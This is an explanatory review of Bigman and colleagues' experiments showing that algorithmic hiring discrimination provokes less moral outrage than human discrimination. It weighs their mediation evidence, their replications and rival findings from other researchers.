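# Bigman and colleagues on why discrimination by algorithms provokes less moral outrage

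## The question and the reasoning behind the prediction

Employers, lenders, hospitals and parole boards use algorithms to help make decisions about people. Some of these systems treat women, racial minorities or older people worse than others, and psychologists have asked whether the public reacts to this as it would to a prejudiced manager. In eight experiments reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) found that people feel less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. They call this gap the algorithmic outrage deficit and explain it by saying that observers see less prejudice behind an algorithm's decision than behind a person's.

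Yochanan Bigman, the corresponding author, worked at Yale and at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, where Kurt Gray also worked. Desman Wilson and Adam Waytz were at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, and Mads Arnestad was at BI Norwegian Business School. The group presented an early version of the work at the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's conference in 2019. They credit part of the idea to *Feet of Clay*, a Terry Pratchett fantasy novel about golems, servants made of clay.

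Bigman and colleagues then released a preprint, a draft shared before a journal has accepted it, which reported six studies and used the term "algorithmic outrage asymmetry". The final version appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, online in June 2022 and in print in January 2023. It reported eight studies and replaced "asymmetry" with "deficit". The team dropped a study of whether algorithmic discrimination makes people more willing to endorse stereotypes, and added experiments on outrage at the company, praise, humanlike algorithms and legal liability. They also moved several of the preprint's studies to the supplement as replications. They ran the published Study 5 before Studies 1 to 4.

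### The Amazon case

Most of these experiments used stories based on a real case. Dastin (2018) described it in the Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on five people who knew the project. Amazon had been building programs to review résumés since 2014. A team of about a dozen people in Edinburgh made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars.

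Amazon trained the models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 it had realised that their ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models gave lower ratings to résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. They gave higher ratings to résumés with verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat the particular terms it had found neutrally, but they could still have discriminated against women in other ways.

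Bigman and colleagues write that Amazon scrapped the tool amid outrage, but Dastin's chronology does not support this. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017 because executives had lost hope for the project, and the public learned of the tool only in October 2018. Besides being biased, the tool recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random. Accounts also differ on whether recruiters used it. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", while Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations without relying on them alone.

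Bigman and colleagues compare the Amazon case with accusations that Walmart had underpaid women and passed them over for promotion, and remark that Amazon's algorithm seemed to provoke less outrage. This is only an impression, and the use of an algorithm is not the only difference between the cases. The Walmart accusations concerned the pay and careers of employees, whereas Amazon's tool was experimental. A person could reasonably be angrier at Walmart without holding any view about algorithms, so the question needs a controlled comparison.

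### How an algorithm comes to discriminate

Hiring software is appealing partly because human recruiters have a poor record on discrimination. In one well-known field experiment, researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under different names, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more responses than those with Black-sounding names. Researchers and journalists have also documented bias in algorithms, though software has no obvious reason to treat names differently. They found racial bias in algorithms for parole and health care, and bias against women in credit scoring and in the display of career advertisements.

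Companies usually keep their algorithms secret, so outsiders can seldom tell exactly why one discriminates. Bigman and colleagues give three possible causes. A programmer may build in the bias deliberately, for instance by having the system score women lower. Developers may train the system to imitate past human decisions, so that it reproduces any bias in them. Or the data may reflect earlier unfairness less directly. Their example is a hiring algorithm that penalises women because women at the firm have tended to leave sooner, even though they left over a sexist workplace or a lack of promotions.

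Nobody in Dastin's account set out to exclude women, so imitation and skewed data explain the Amazon tool's bias better than deliberate design does. Goodman argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, that software that looks for résumés like those in its training data is "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce. This can happen even if no one at the company dislikes women.

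Ordinary people do not seem to have a settled view of how algorithms come to discriminate. In a short side study, Bigman and colleagues told 183 participants about a screening algorithm that discriminated against women. The researchers asked how far its developers had trained it to mimic previous decisions, follow its programmers' views, or make independent decisions. Participants agreed with all three accounts to about the same degree.

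### Reasons to expect more outrage, and less

Moral outrage here means the anger, outrage and disgust at a wrong that people report on rating scales. Outraged people are more willing to punish unfairness and to join collective action against it, and they sometimes boycott companies that discriminate. If people feel less outrage when software discriminates, they may also put less pressure on whoever uses the software.

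There are decent grounds for predicting that discrimination by algorithms would provoke more outrage than discrimination by people. One reason is that a single hiring administrator might discriminate against hundreds of applicants, while an algorithm can process thousands, and people consider the size of a harm when they judge it. The experiments do little to test this argument, however, because the human and the algorithm in the stories do the same job at the same company.

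The novelty of algorithmic hiring might also have added to outrage. People tend to judge common behaviour more leniently because they treat what is usual as acceptable. If everybody evades taxes, for example, tax evasion seems less wrong. Algorithmic hiring was unusual when Bigman and colleagues wrote, so a company that discriminated in this way might have looked especially bad. It is now less unusual. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, a survey that circulated in May 2026, 73% of employers said they used AI in hiring decisions. The company sells résumé services, so the figure deserves some caution, but there is little doubt that the use of AI in hiring is growing. If novelty does add to outrage, the outrage deficit should grow as the practice becomes ordinary.

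Bigman and colleagues nevertheless predicted less outrage, because people consider a wrongdoer's motives when judging a wrong. They judge someone who kills one person to save five less harshly than someone who kills out of a wish to kill. Bigman and colleagues combine this with research on mind perception, the extent to which people see something as able to think, plan and feel. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, a 2018 paper by Bigman and Gray that the later paper builds on, describes two dimensions of mind perception. Agency is the capacity to reason, plan and carry out intentions, and experience is the capacity for emotions and sensations such as fear and pain. People credit machines with some agency, though less than an adult human has, and with almost no experience.

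Prejudice, in the ordinary sense, involves dislike, which is a feeling. Someone who thinks a program feels nothing will find it hard to believe that it dislikes women, and will look for another reason why it gives them low ratings. If outrage depends on perceived prejudice, people should be less outraged when a program discriminates than when a person does. The argument doesn't rule out that people may see prejudice in the programmers who built the system.

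There is some tension between the two papers. The 2018 work found that people object to machines making moral decisions, partly because machines lack a full mind. That perceived lack should reduce anger at a biased rating, but it could also increase anger at a company for letting a machine make the decision. These reactions have different targets, so a study has to separate them to understand either one.

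### Why motive matters so much in hiring

Employers weigh education, experience, skills and a vague quality of "fit", so almost any rejection has several possible explanations. When a man gets the job over a woman, sexism may be the reason, or he may have looked better qualified. This ambiguity also helps make hiring discrimination hard to prove in court, and it leads observers to rely on general cues about the decision-maker. Bigman and colleagues give the example of a woman who rejects a qualified woman. People may be slower to see discrimination in this case because they assume that women are not prejudiced against women. They might similarly assume that an algorithm is not prejudiced.

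The experiments involve less ambiguity than real life. Participants learn outright that the screener systematically rated women lower or penalised them, so they mainly have to guess why.

Bigman and colleagues distinguish motivation from intention. They define discrimination as intentional when people act believing that a certain outcome will follow, and motivation as the reason they act. Suppose a man mows his lawn early on a Sunday, knowing that the noise will wake the family next door. In this sense he wakes them intentionally, whether he wants to finish before it rains or get back at them for a loud party. Most neighbours would be angrier if he did it for revenge. Similarly, a manager who knowingly rejects women may do so because he holds them in contempt or because he thinks his clients prefer dealing with men. He discriminates intentionally in both cases, but only contempt counts as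 prejudiced motivation, meaning the dislike of or bias against a group that an observer believes lies behind a decision.

Earlier research on outrage had mostly compared intentional with unintentional harm. Bigman and colleagues claim that motive also affects outrage. Someone could accept that a program rejects women on purpose, in some sense, and still deny that it is motivated by prejudice.

### A first look at survey data

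The preprint opened with a reanalysis of a 2017 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Pew had asked 2,090 Americans to imagine that computer programs score job applicants without human involvement and that employers then rank and hire people by those scores. Bigman and colleagues counted 1,578 respondents (75.5%) who would not want to apply for such a job and 498 (23.8%) who would; 14 did not answer. Of those who would apply, 212 (42.6%) gave as a reason that the program would be fairer or less biased. Only 27 of those who would not, under 2%, mentioned fairness or bias as a worry. The researchers concluded that people have misgivings about hiring algorithms but believe they are fairer than humans.

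Pew Research Center's *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017) reports 76% unwilling and 22% willing, with 35% of the willing giving fairness as their reason. Pew weights its answers to match the US population, while the preprint's percentages are unweighted shares of the people who answered. The weighting probably explains some of the difference, and the two teams may also have sorted the written answers differently.

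The data don't support so strong a conclusion on either count. The 212 people who praised the program's fairness are about a tenth of everyone who read the scenario. The others explained their choice in their own words, and a person who refuses because a computer cannot judge character has not said that it is unbiased. Pew also asked a more direct question, and the answers point the other way. While 27% thought a program would do better than humans at hiring people from a diverse range of backgrounds, a larger share thought it would do worse.

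Later polling supports the premise of Bigman and colleagues better. In Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), 47% of Americans said AI would do better than humans at treating all job applicants the same way, while 15% said it would do worse. Two-thirds still would not want to apply for a job if AI helped make the hiring decision. Pew warns against comparing these results directly with those from 2017 because the questions differed.

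Even if the public firmly believed that algorithms are fair, it would still be unclear how people would react to an unfair one. They might feel more let down, and so angrier, because they had expected better.

### How the experiments work

Bigman and colleagues therefore turned to vignette experiments, in which people read different versions of a short story and rate what happened. In their usual story, a fictional technology company called AeonTech hires almost no women because its initial screening gives women fewer stars than men. Some participants read that a human resources specialist awarded the stars, and others read that a self-learning system named SigmaEvalu8 did. Because participants are assigned to versions at random, a reliable difference in outrage between the groups must come from the change of screener. The method measures what people report about an invented company, which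 may not match what they would do about a real one.

Psychologists often express the size of a difference as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. By convention, a *d* of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In an experiment by Bigman and Gray, for example, participants rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it was for a human driver or a computer program to make life-and-death decisions on the road. The average was 4.33 for the human and 2.80 for the program, a gap of 1.53 points. The standard deviation was roughly 0.96, so *d* was 1.60, a very large effect.

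Mediation analysis estimates how much of one variable's effect on another occurs through a third, in this case perceived prejudice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outrage is 8 points lower and perceived prejudice 10 points lower when the screener is an algorithm rather than a human. Suppose also that, among people who read the same version, each extra point of perceived prejudice is associated with 0.6 points more outrage. Perceived prejudice then accounts for 10 × 0.6 = 6 of the 8 points. Researchers call these 6 points the indirect effect and the remaining 2 the direct effect.

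The weak spot in the calculation is the 0.6, because participants are randomly assigned to a story but not to an opinion of the screener's motives. Some may call the screener prejudiced because they are already furious, and the calculation would come out the same. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that mediation gives only limited support to a causal claim, and in two later experiments they try to change the perceived prejudice directly.

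## How much less outrage, and among whom

In both versions of the AeonTech story, the screener (a human resources specialist in one, SigmaEvalu8 in the other) handles only the first stage of hiring. A committee of executives then reviews the applications with the highest star ratings, so a low rating is enough to end an application, but the screener alone can't hire anyone. Outside auditors trace the shortage of women to the first stage.

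### What people see behind the ratings

For Study 1, Bigman and colleagues recruited 240 Americans through Prolific, an online research panel, and analysed the answers of the 230 who passed their checks. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with various statements. Four of these concerned prejudiced motivation: that the screener was sexist, was prejudiced, disliked women, and did not want to hire women for high-skilled jobs. Average agreement was 54.0 for the algorithm and 72.4 for the human (*d* = 0.69).

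Participants also considered the algorithm more objective than the human, at 51.0 against 25.5 (*d* = 1.04). Part of that gap follows almost by definition, since one of the three statements they rated was that the screener is "data-driven". More surprisingly, they agreed less that the algorithm had discriminated (80.2 against 89.1, *d* = 0.41), though they had all just read that it gave women lower ratings. Two of the three statements about discrimination were only that the screener treated men and women differently, so some people seem reluctant to apply even a fairly neutral description of discrimination to a program.

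The average score of 54 is slightly above the midpoint of the scale, so participants did not clear the algorithm of prejudice. Some may have meant only that its results were sexist. A program could be "sexist" in its effects without disliking anybody, and the average across the four statements does not show which ones participants accepted.

In a follow-up, 216 participants explained the discrimination in their own words, and two coders judged whether each answer pointed to data or to prejudice. Prejudice again came up less for the algorithm (*d* = 0.74). (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the researchers describe the result as consistent with Study 1.) This is useful evidence because nobody had suggested a motive to the participants. The pattern may not be universal, because Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) reported the opposite from four studies in *People See Algorithms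 As More Sexist Than Humans*.

### The gap in outrage

Study 2 used almost the same story and added questions about outrage. Bigman and colleagues recruited 804 Americans and analysed responses from 770 of them. Participants rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they were at the screener's "discriminatory actions". The researchers asked about the actions rather than the screener itself because people might think it makes no sense to be angry with an algorithm. Average outrage was 61.1 for the algorithm and 73.4 for the human, a gap of 12.3 points (*d* = 0.42).

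The effect is small to medium. In a randomly chosen pair of readers, one from each version, the reader of the human version would be more outraged about 62% of the time. Discrimination by the algorithm still made people angry, and many of them were angrier than the typical reader of the human version.

Perceived prejudice accounts for the gap almost exactly. Participants rated the algorithm's prejudiced motivation at 59.4 and the human's at 74.7, a difference of 15.3 points. Among people who read the same version, each extra point of perceived prejudice went with about 0.85 points more outrage. Multiplying the two gives 15.3 × 0.85 ≈ 13 points, against the observed 12.3. The small remainder runs in the other direction and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. (The paper's own coefficients are half as large, because its authors code the two versions as −1 and 1, which are two units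 apart.)

Participants also rated whether the screener "intended not to hire women", and this gap was even wider, with ratings of 54.1 for the algorithm and 74.8 for the human. When Bigman and colleagues analyzed motive and intention together, motive accounted for about 10.6 points of the outrage gap and intention for about 4.1. These add up to more than the total gap of 12.3 because the remaining direct effect is again in the opposite direction. Motive therefore still matters after controlling for intention, but intention seems to contribute too.

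The comparison is probably biased somewhat toward motive. The researchers measured motive with four statements and intention with one, and an average of four answers is usually less noisy than a single answer. One of the motive statements, that the screener does not want to hire women for high-skilled jobs, also means nearly the same as the intention statement, so a participant would have to notice a subtle difference to agree with one and reject the other. The questions therefore do not cleanly separate intention (waking the neighbours knowingly) from motive (waking them for revenge), although the distinction is clear enough in principle.

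The analysis also cannot show that perceived prejudice causes outrage. Outrage may affect how people see the motive. People who care a great deal about sexism will also tend to give high ratings on both scales, which links the two even if neither affects the other. In addition, participants rated the screener's motives just before their own outrage, which may have led them to give motives more weight.

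Other variables can pass the same statistical test. Xu, Yu and Peng (2022), in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less desire for moral punishment than human discrimination*, found that people want to punish a discriminating algorithm less than a discriminating human, and used a mediation analysis to attribute this to a belief that algorithms have less free will. Perceived free will and perceived prejudice are probably correlated, so a successful mediation through one is weak evidence against the other.

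### Race, age and a British sample

Bigman and colleagues ran five further experiments, replications A to E, in which a human or an algorithm made the actual hiring decision. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how outraged they were and how unjust, immoral and wrong the actions were. In all five experiments, they were less outraged at the algorithm than at the human. The team reported these experiments in the supplement because they considered the design of Study 2 less ambiguous.

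| Experiment | Discrimination by | Participants | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | Gender | 770 | 0.42 |
| Replication A | Race | 122 | 0.80 |
| Replication B | Age | 241 | 0.34 |
| Replication C | Gender | 241 | 0.46 |
| Replication D (UK) | Gender | 1,503 | 0.26 |
| Replication E | Race | 240 | 0.39 |
| Study 5 (Norway) | Gender | 155 | 0.34 |

The 0.80 for race in replication A is weak evidence that race produces an especially large gap. It comes from the smallest sample in the table, and small samples give erratic estimates. Replication E also concerned race, had twice as many participants and found an effect half the size. In their preprint, Bigman and colleagues also appear to list replication A among the experiments they did not preregister, meaning that they had not publicly recorded their plan before collecting the data.

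Replication D is the best guide to the general public because its sample was by far the largest and was chosen to resemble the UK population. It also produced the smallest effect. The average *d* across all seven experiments, weighted by number of participants, is about 0.35, so a reasonable guess for the true gap is between 0.25 and 0.4 standard deviations.

In the British data, the gap may also depend on who is judging. Men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a human did. Among women, the gap was smaller and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = .052). The difference between the men's and women's gaps was significant (*p* = .025) but very small. Bigman and colleagues had not planned this comparison and call for further research. It is plausible that people in the group that suffers the discrimination care more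 about the outcome and less about the motive, but one unplanned result is weak evidence for this.

### Technology workers in Norway

To examine whether people are lenient towards algorithms because they do not understand them, Bigman and colleagues surveyed technology workers at five Norwegian firms that provide financial and business software. In Study 5, the workers imagined that their own company had given "ultimate power" over hiring programmers and engineers to either COMPNET, a computer program, or Mr. Davie, a human resources specialist. In both cases, the screener penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as Amazon's tool had.

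Among the 155 workers in the analysis, outrage averaged 6.16 at the program and 6.60 at Mr. Davie, on a scale from 1 to 7 (*p* = .033). Both averages are close to the top of the scale. Many of the workers who judged Mr. Davie could hardly have expressed more outrage, so the measured gap may be smaller than the real one.

The workers also said how worried they would be, whether the company should replace the screener, and whether it should apologise, conduct an audit and try to hire more women. Bigman and colleagues found no significant difference on any of these measures. With so few participants, they could easily have missed a modest difference, but the result gives little reason to assume that people who are slightly less outraged also want less done to remedy the discrimination.

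Workers rated their knowledge of AI against that of the average Norwegian, and the gap in outrage was larger among those who rated it higher. There was no gap among people one standard deviation below the sample's average, a gap of about 0.4 points at the average, and a gap of about 0.9 points one standard deviation above it. The American Psychological Association nevertheless wrote in its press release, *People less outraged by gender discrimination caused by algorithms* (2022), that knowledge "didn't appear to make a difference". Knowledgeable workers were still less outraged by the program, but the gap varied significantly with knowledge (*p* = .015), in the opposite direction to what the ignorance explanation predicts.

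This finding also calls for caution, because it depends on one question in a small sample and people often rate their own expertise inaccurately. Outrage at the program decreased as self-rated knowledge rose, but that trend alone was just short of significance (*p* = .054). Bigman and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people have different beliefs about why algorithms discriminate, which seems plausible, but the survey did not ask about those beliefs. An engineer, for example, may first think of skewed training data, while a layperson thinks of a sexist programmer.

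### Enlarged samples and lost participants

Bigman and colleagues enlarged two of the main experiments after the first results were not significant. Study 2 began with 240 participants and found no significant difference in outrage (*p* = .098). The team then preregistered a larger sample and recruited until they had about 800. Study 6, which mainly tests whether the identity of the programmers matters, began with 480 participants across four versions of a story. Its basic comparison of a human with an algorithm was also not significant (*p* = .115), so the team preregistered and recruited another 480.

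Researchers who add participants only after a disappointing result are more likely to get the answer they want by chance. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. If they test once, double the sample and test again, that risk rises to about 8%. If they keep adding participants and testing indefinitely, they will eventually find a difference even if none exists.

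Bigman and colleagues disclosed both sample enlargements and applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With two tests, the *p*-value must be below .025. The outrage gaps in Study 2 (*p* < .001) and Study 6 (*p* = .006, *d* = 0.28) are both well below that threshold. The correction does not account for further samples the team might have collected if the second attempt had also failed. This hardly matters for Study 2, where the result is far too strong to be explained by a few extra looks at the data, but it leaves slightly more doubt about Study 6.

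The early failures are also to be expected if the effect is real but modest. After exclusions, the first sample of Study 6 probably had about 100 people in each group. With groups of that size, a true *d* of 0.28 would reach significance only about half the time. The first samples were too small, so enlarging them was sensible, though starting with more people would have been better.

Exclusions are a concern mainly in Studies 5 and 6. Studies 1 and 2 each lost about 4% of their participants to failed checks, too few to matter much. But the researchers excluded 51 of the 206 people who finished the survey in Study 5, and 181 of 964 in Study 6. For the check in both studies, participants had to say whether a human or a program had made the decisions. If readers of one version are more likely to get this wrong, the people who remain in the two groups may differ in other ways, and random assignment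 no longer guarantees a fair comparison. Study 5 ended with 71 people in the algorithm group and 84 in the human group, an imbalance that could easily be due to chance.

All these experiments also relied on bystanders judging an invented case, and even the Norwegian workers only imagined that it had happened at their company. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that victims of discrimination may react differently.

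### What other researchers found

Other teams mostly agree on the direction of the gap but disagree on its size. Xu and colleagues ran six experiments on discrimination by gender, ethnicity, age and educational background. In the first, people wanted to punish the algorithm less than the human, but the difference was only marginally significant (*d* = 0.27, *p* = .073). The difference was larger in the second (*d* = 0.38). These figures are close to those of Bigman and colleagues, although they measure the desire to punish rather than outrage.

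Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) report a weaker effect in *How Humans Judge Machines*. They presented scenarios to 5,904 people in the United States, with 150 to 200 in each group. The scenarios described either a manager, university recruiter or police squad treating Hispanic, African American or Asian people unfairly, or a machine doing the same. Participants consistently saw the humans as more intentional and more responsible. They also judged the humans' actions to be morally worse, and in several scenarios more harmful, particularly in university admissions that disadvantaged African American and Hispanic applicants. But the researchers call these patterns "relatively weak". In an interview with City Journal, Hidalgo said that people judge biased humans and machines "quite similarly", with a small tendency to be harsher on the humans.

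The difference in questions can't fully explain the contrast. Hidalgo and colleagues asked about wrongness and harm where Study 2 asked about anger, but the five replications also included questions about wrongness and still found a gap. Sample size probably matters more. If the true *d* is 0.26, as in the British sample, groups of 150 to 200 people would show a significant difference only about two times in three, so several scenarios would look like ties. The two sets of results are compatible if the gap is real and fairly small, and "quite similarly" is a reasonable description of a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation.

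A more recent study, *When AI is sexist* (Akay, Kanero and Bagci, 2026), measured perceived threat rather than outrage. Each of 337 participants in Türkiye and 342 in the United States read one of three invented news reports, about AI systems discriminating against women, human experts or officials doing so, or an unrelated subject. Participants then rated how much the AI systems or people in the report could harm women, for example by damaging their health. In Türkiye the average was 5.56 out of 7 for the humans and 4.52 for AI, a fairly large difference. The American participants also saw AI as the lesser threat, though the evidence there was weaker (*p* = .036).

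The amount of discrimination people saw in the two reports did not differ significantly in either country. They recognised the discrimination by AI and still found it less threatening. Men and women did not differ significantly in this respect either, so the study does not support the hint in the British data that women are less lenient towards algorithms.

Akay and colleagues also asked how willing people were to donate, protest or sign a petition for women's equal treatment. Willingness did not differ significantly between those who read about discrimination by AI, those who read about discrimination by humans, and the control group. Since reading about discrimination by humans did not make people more willing to act, the experiment could not show whether discrimination by AI motivates them less, or whether the outrage gap has practical consequences.

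In *For Me or Against Me?*, Choi and Chao (2024) studied how people judge decisions that affect them, using six experiments with 2,794 participants. In most of the experiments, participants imagined that a human resources manager or an AI system had decided, for example, whether they or a colleague deserved a bonus. They considered the two equally fair when the decision went in their favour, but considered the AI fairer when it went against them. The difference was about half a point to three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale in the first two experiments. Seeing the AI as fairer made the unfavourable decision more acceptable to them.

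One of these experiments subjected participants to a real inconvenience, though with trivial stakes, instead of asking them to imagine a case. Students practised clicking on dots as they appeared on a screen, then were told that either an AI or a research assistant had judged their performance unsatisfactory, and all had to complete five more rounds. Those who thought the AI had judged them considered the judgment fairer, apparently because they saw AI as unemotional.

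These experiments suggest that a person who loses out to an algorithm may be slower to suspect bias. They do not show that victims forgive a biased algorithm, because none of the decisions was clearly discriminatory. In their last experiment, Choi and Chao told some participants that AI can learn to copy biased human decisions, and concluded that this warning removed AI's advantage over the manager. But the warning seems to have cut the advantage by only a little under half. The analysis compares each group with the average of all three, and the coefficients imply that AI scored 0.29 points above the manager without the warning and 0.16 points above with it. Participants who read about AeonTech had much more than a general warning, since an audit had already found the bias. Rejected applicants seldom have access to such findings.

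## Is perceived prejudice the cause?

The mediation result in Study 2 does not show that perceived prejudice causes outrage. A better test is to vary how prejudiced the screener seems, again assigning participants to versions at random, and see whether outrage changes too. If it does, the cause must be the change in the story rather than participants' existing views about sexism.

This still leaves room for error, because researchers can't directly change what a reader believes about motive. They have to change the story, which may affect outrage for reasons unrelated to motive. Bigman and colleagues changed the story in two quite different ways, in Studies 6 and 7.

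### Sexist and egalitarian programmers

For Study 6, Bigman and colleagues enlarged their sample to 964 people in the US and Canada and analysed the answers of 783. Participants read a story much like the one in Study 5, but imagined that it had happened at Amazon. Some read about Mr. Davie and others about the program, CompNet.

Two more groups read about CompNet and also about its developer, a company called Beyond Computers. In one version, men founded and run the company, 95% of its programmers are men, it pays men more, and it has a reputation in the industry as a hostile place for women to work. In the other, women founded and run the company, and it employs equal numbers of male and female programmers and pays them the same.

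| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice (1–7) | Outrage (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. Davie | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| CompNet, from the sexist company | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| CompNet, nothing said about its makers | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| CompNet, from the egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

Outrage and perceived prejudice follow the same order. The difference in outrage between the two versions of Beyond Computers (*d* = 0.79) is far larger than the basic gap between Mr. Davie and CompNet (*d* = 0.28). When the program came from a sexist company, the outrage deficit almost disappeared.

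There was no sign here that people are angrier when a company with a good social record behaves badly. Some earlier research suggests that they are, presumably because they expected better.

Bigman and colleagues suggest two reasons why a program might seem to share its makers' prejudice. People sometimes treat an object as tainted by a person they despise, as when they refuse to wear a shirt that Hitler once wore. They may also simply think that sexist programmers write sexist software. In that case they are angry about the programmers' prejudice and don't have to believe that CompNet itself dislikes women.

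The researchers also worry about a halo effect, in which a general impression affects more specific judgments. A reader who has just learned that a company underpays women may be angrier about anything connected with it, whatever they think of CompNet's motives.

The averages give this worry some support. Perceived prejudice fell by 0.90 points and outrage by 0.33 between Mr. Davie and the CompNet version with no information about its makers. Between that version and the egalitarian one, perceived prejudice fell by only 0.41 points, but outrage by 0.56. If prejudice were the only influence and each point had the same effect on outrage, outrage should have fallen by about 0.15 in the second comparison. Goodwill towards a company that treats women well could explain the rest of the drop. Some of the mismatch may come from the outrage scale, since averages close to 6 out of 7 leave little room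 for the angriest groups to differ.

### A program with its own tastes

Study 7 avoids the halo problem by leaving out the programmers. Every participant read about an algorithm, SigmaEvalu8 at AeonTech, and the researchers varied only how humanlike it sounded. They wanted to encourage anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits, such as preferences or beliefs, to nonhuman things.

Bigman and colleagues recruited 801 Americans and analysed data from 737 of them. Half the participants read that the algorithm was "just like a human being", developed tastes from past applications, and selected people it liked. The other half read that it was a tool, like a supercomputer, that calculated which features of an application predicted good performance. In both versions, the algorithm gave women lower ratings.

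The descriptions partly worked. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the humanlike algorithm's likeness to a human at 40.2 and the tool's at 19.9, but they still saw the humanlike algorithm as more like a machine (67.2) than a person. Perceived prejudice rose from 46.4 for the tool to 59.8 for the humanlike algorithm (*d* = 0.43), a difference nearly as large as the one between the human and the algorithm in Study 2.

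Outrage did not rise, although Bigman and colleagues had predicted it would. It averaged 51.8 for the humanlike algorithm and 52.1 for the tool (*p* = .905).

A small sample is unlikely to explain this. Among people who read the same version, each extra point of perceived prejudice went with 0.68 points more outrage, so the 13.4-point rise in perceived prejudice should have added about 9 points of outrage. The averages are precise enough to make a rise in outrage of more than about 5 points unlikely.

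Bigman and colleagues nevertheless count Study 7 as support for their theory, because of the mediation analysis. They report an indirect effect of +4.55 through perceived prejudice and a direct effect of −4.40, which almost cancel. (As in Study 2, these coefficients are half the differences in points, so the effects are about +9.1 and −8.8 points on the outrage scale.) They think the humanlike description increased outrage by making people see more prejudice, but also reduced it by making people more trusting and forgiving. Other studies have found that people trust humanlike machines more and forgive them more readily, but Study 7 measured neither trust nor forgiveness.

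The cancellation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the direct and indirect effects must add up to the total effect. When the total is close to zero, the two must be nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. This would happen even if perceived prejudice had no influence on outrage, and the two went together only because people who care about sexism give high ratings on both. The humanlike description would still raise the prejudice ratings, and multiplying that rise by 0.68 would still give a positive indirect effect. Since outrage had not moved, the direct effect would have to be negative and of the same size. The analysis would therefore give the same numbers whether the description had two opposing effects on outrage or none.

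In their general discussion, Bigman and colleagues write that the humanlike description increased outrage through perceived prejudice. This describes the estimated indirect effect, but readers could easily take it to mean that people were angrier.

The theory has a fair defence. In the humanlike version, the algorithm had formed "humanlike preferences for a particular social category", so participants who agreed that it did not want to hire women may have been repeating the story. A preference learned from old applications is also a fairly unemotional kind of prejudice, and may not provoke the anger that contempt does. But if so, the prejudice scale does not measure what causes outrage very well, which weakens the mediation results in the other studies too.

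Study 7 is the cleaner of the two experiments, and its main prediction failed. The prediction in Study 6 held, but the story used there changed much more than the program's perceived motive. The results could both be explained if people become angrier when they can see prejudiced people behind an algorithm, but attributing something like prejudice to the algorithm itself makes little difference. Bigman and colleagues did not set out to test this explanation. It would preserve most of their central idea about prejudice, but the prejudice that matters would be that of the software's makers.

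### Equal treatment by blind rules

A rival explanation is that people feel less outrage because they see less bias. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, found that when a decision produces a gender or racial disparity, people are less likely to see it as biased if an algorithm made it rather than a human. They attribute this to a belief that algorithms "decontextualize" decisions by ignoring what is particular about each person and applying the same rules to everyone. People who believe this expect equal treatment from an algorithm, so they are slower to suspect bias when the results are unequal.

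The same belief can make people doubt the victims. If everyone faces the same rules and women still score lower, an observer may conclude that the women were less qualified. Bonezzi and Ostinelli report that the gap in perceived bias leads people to endorse stereotypes that fuel discrimination and makes them less willing to act against potentially discriminatory outcomes. They found the gap in both stigmatised groups and the general population.

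According to Bonezzi and Ostinelli, people see an unequal outcome but do not recognize it as discrimination. Bigman and colleagues hold that people do recognize the discrimination but do not attribute it to dislike of women. An algorithm that weighed every applicant's circumstances but had no feelings would test the two theories. People should stop giving it the benefit of the doubt if Bonezzi and Ostinelli are right, but continue to do so if Bigman and colleagues are.

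Some of the data from the AeonTech experiments fit either theory. Participants in Study 1 considered the algorithm much more objective than the human, and they agreed somewhat less that it had discriminated. But Bonezzi and Ostinelli's explanation should matter most when nobody knows whether an unequal result is unfair. The AeonTech story removes most of that doubt, and people were still less outraged at the algorithm. So the belief in blind rules probably doesn't fully explain the outrage gap.

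The difference in ambiguity may also explain why Study 3 found no effect on stereotypes. After participants had read about the discrimination, Bigman and colleagues asked how much they agreed that men are statistically better at maths than women. Average agreement was 19.8 out of 100 when the algorithm had discriminated and 19.7 when the human had. Participants who already know that the ratings were discriminatory have less reason to attribute them to women's ability.

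### Algorithms as more sexist than humans

The poster by Surdel and colleagues, which Bigman co-authored, is a more direct challenge. They presented it at the Association for Psychological Science's convention in Chicago in May 2022, a month before the outrage paper appeared online. In four studies with 1,252 participants, they found that people saw algorithms as more motivated by sexism than a human who discriminated in the same way. They noted that their result contrasted with earlier work but did not explain why.

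The poster does not seem to have led to a full paper. *Judging Robot Ability*, a later paper by Surdel, Bigman and colleagues, reports six studies on a different subject, how people form impressions of a robot's competence. The poster's abstract does not describe the stories or the questions, so any explanation of the conflict is partly guesswork. Participants may have been thinking of the people who built the algorithm, as they seem to have done in Study 6. They may also have reasoned that a program that consistently marks women down must contain a rule against them, while a person can have many reasons for rejecting a woman.

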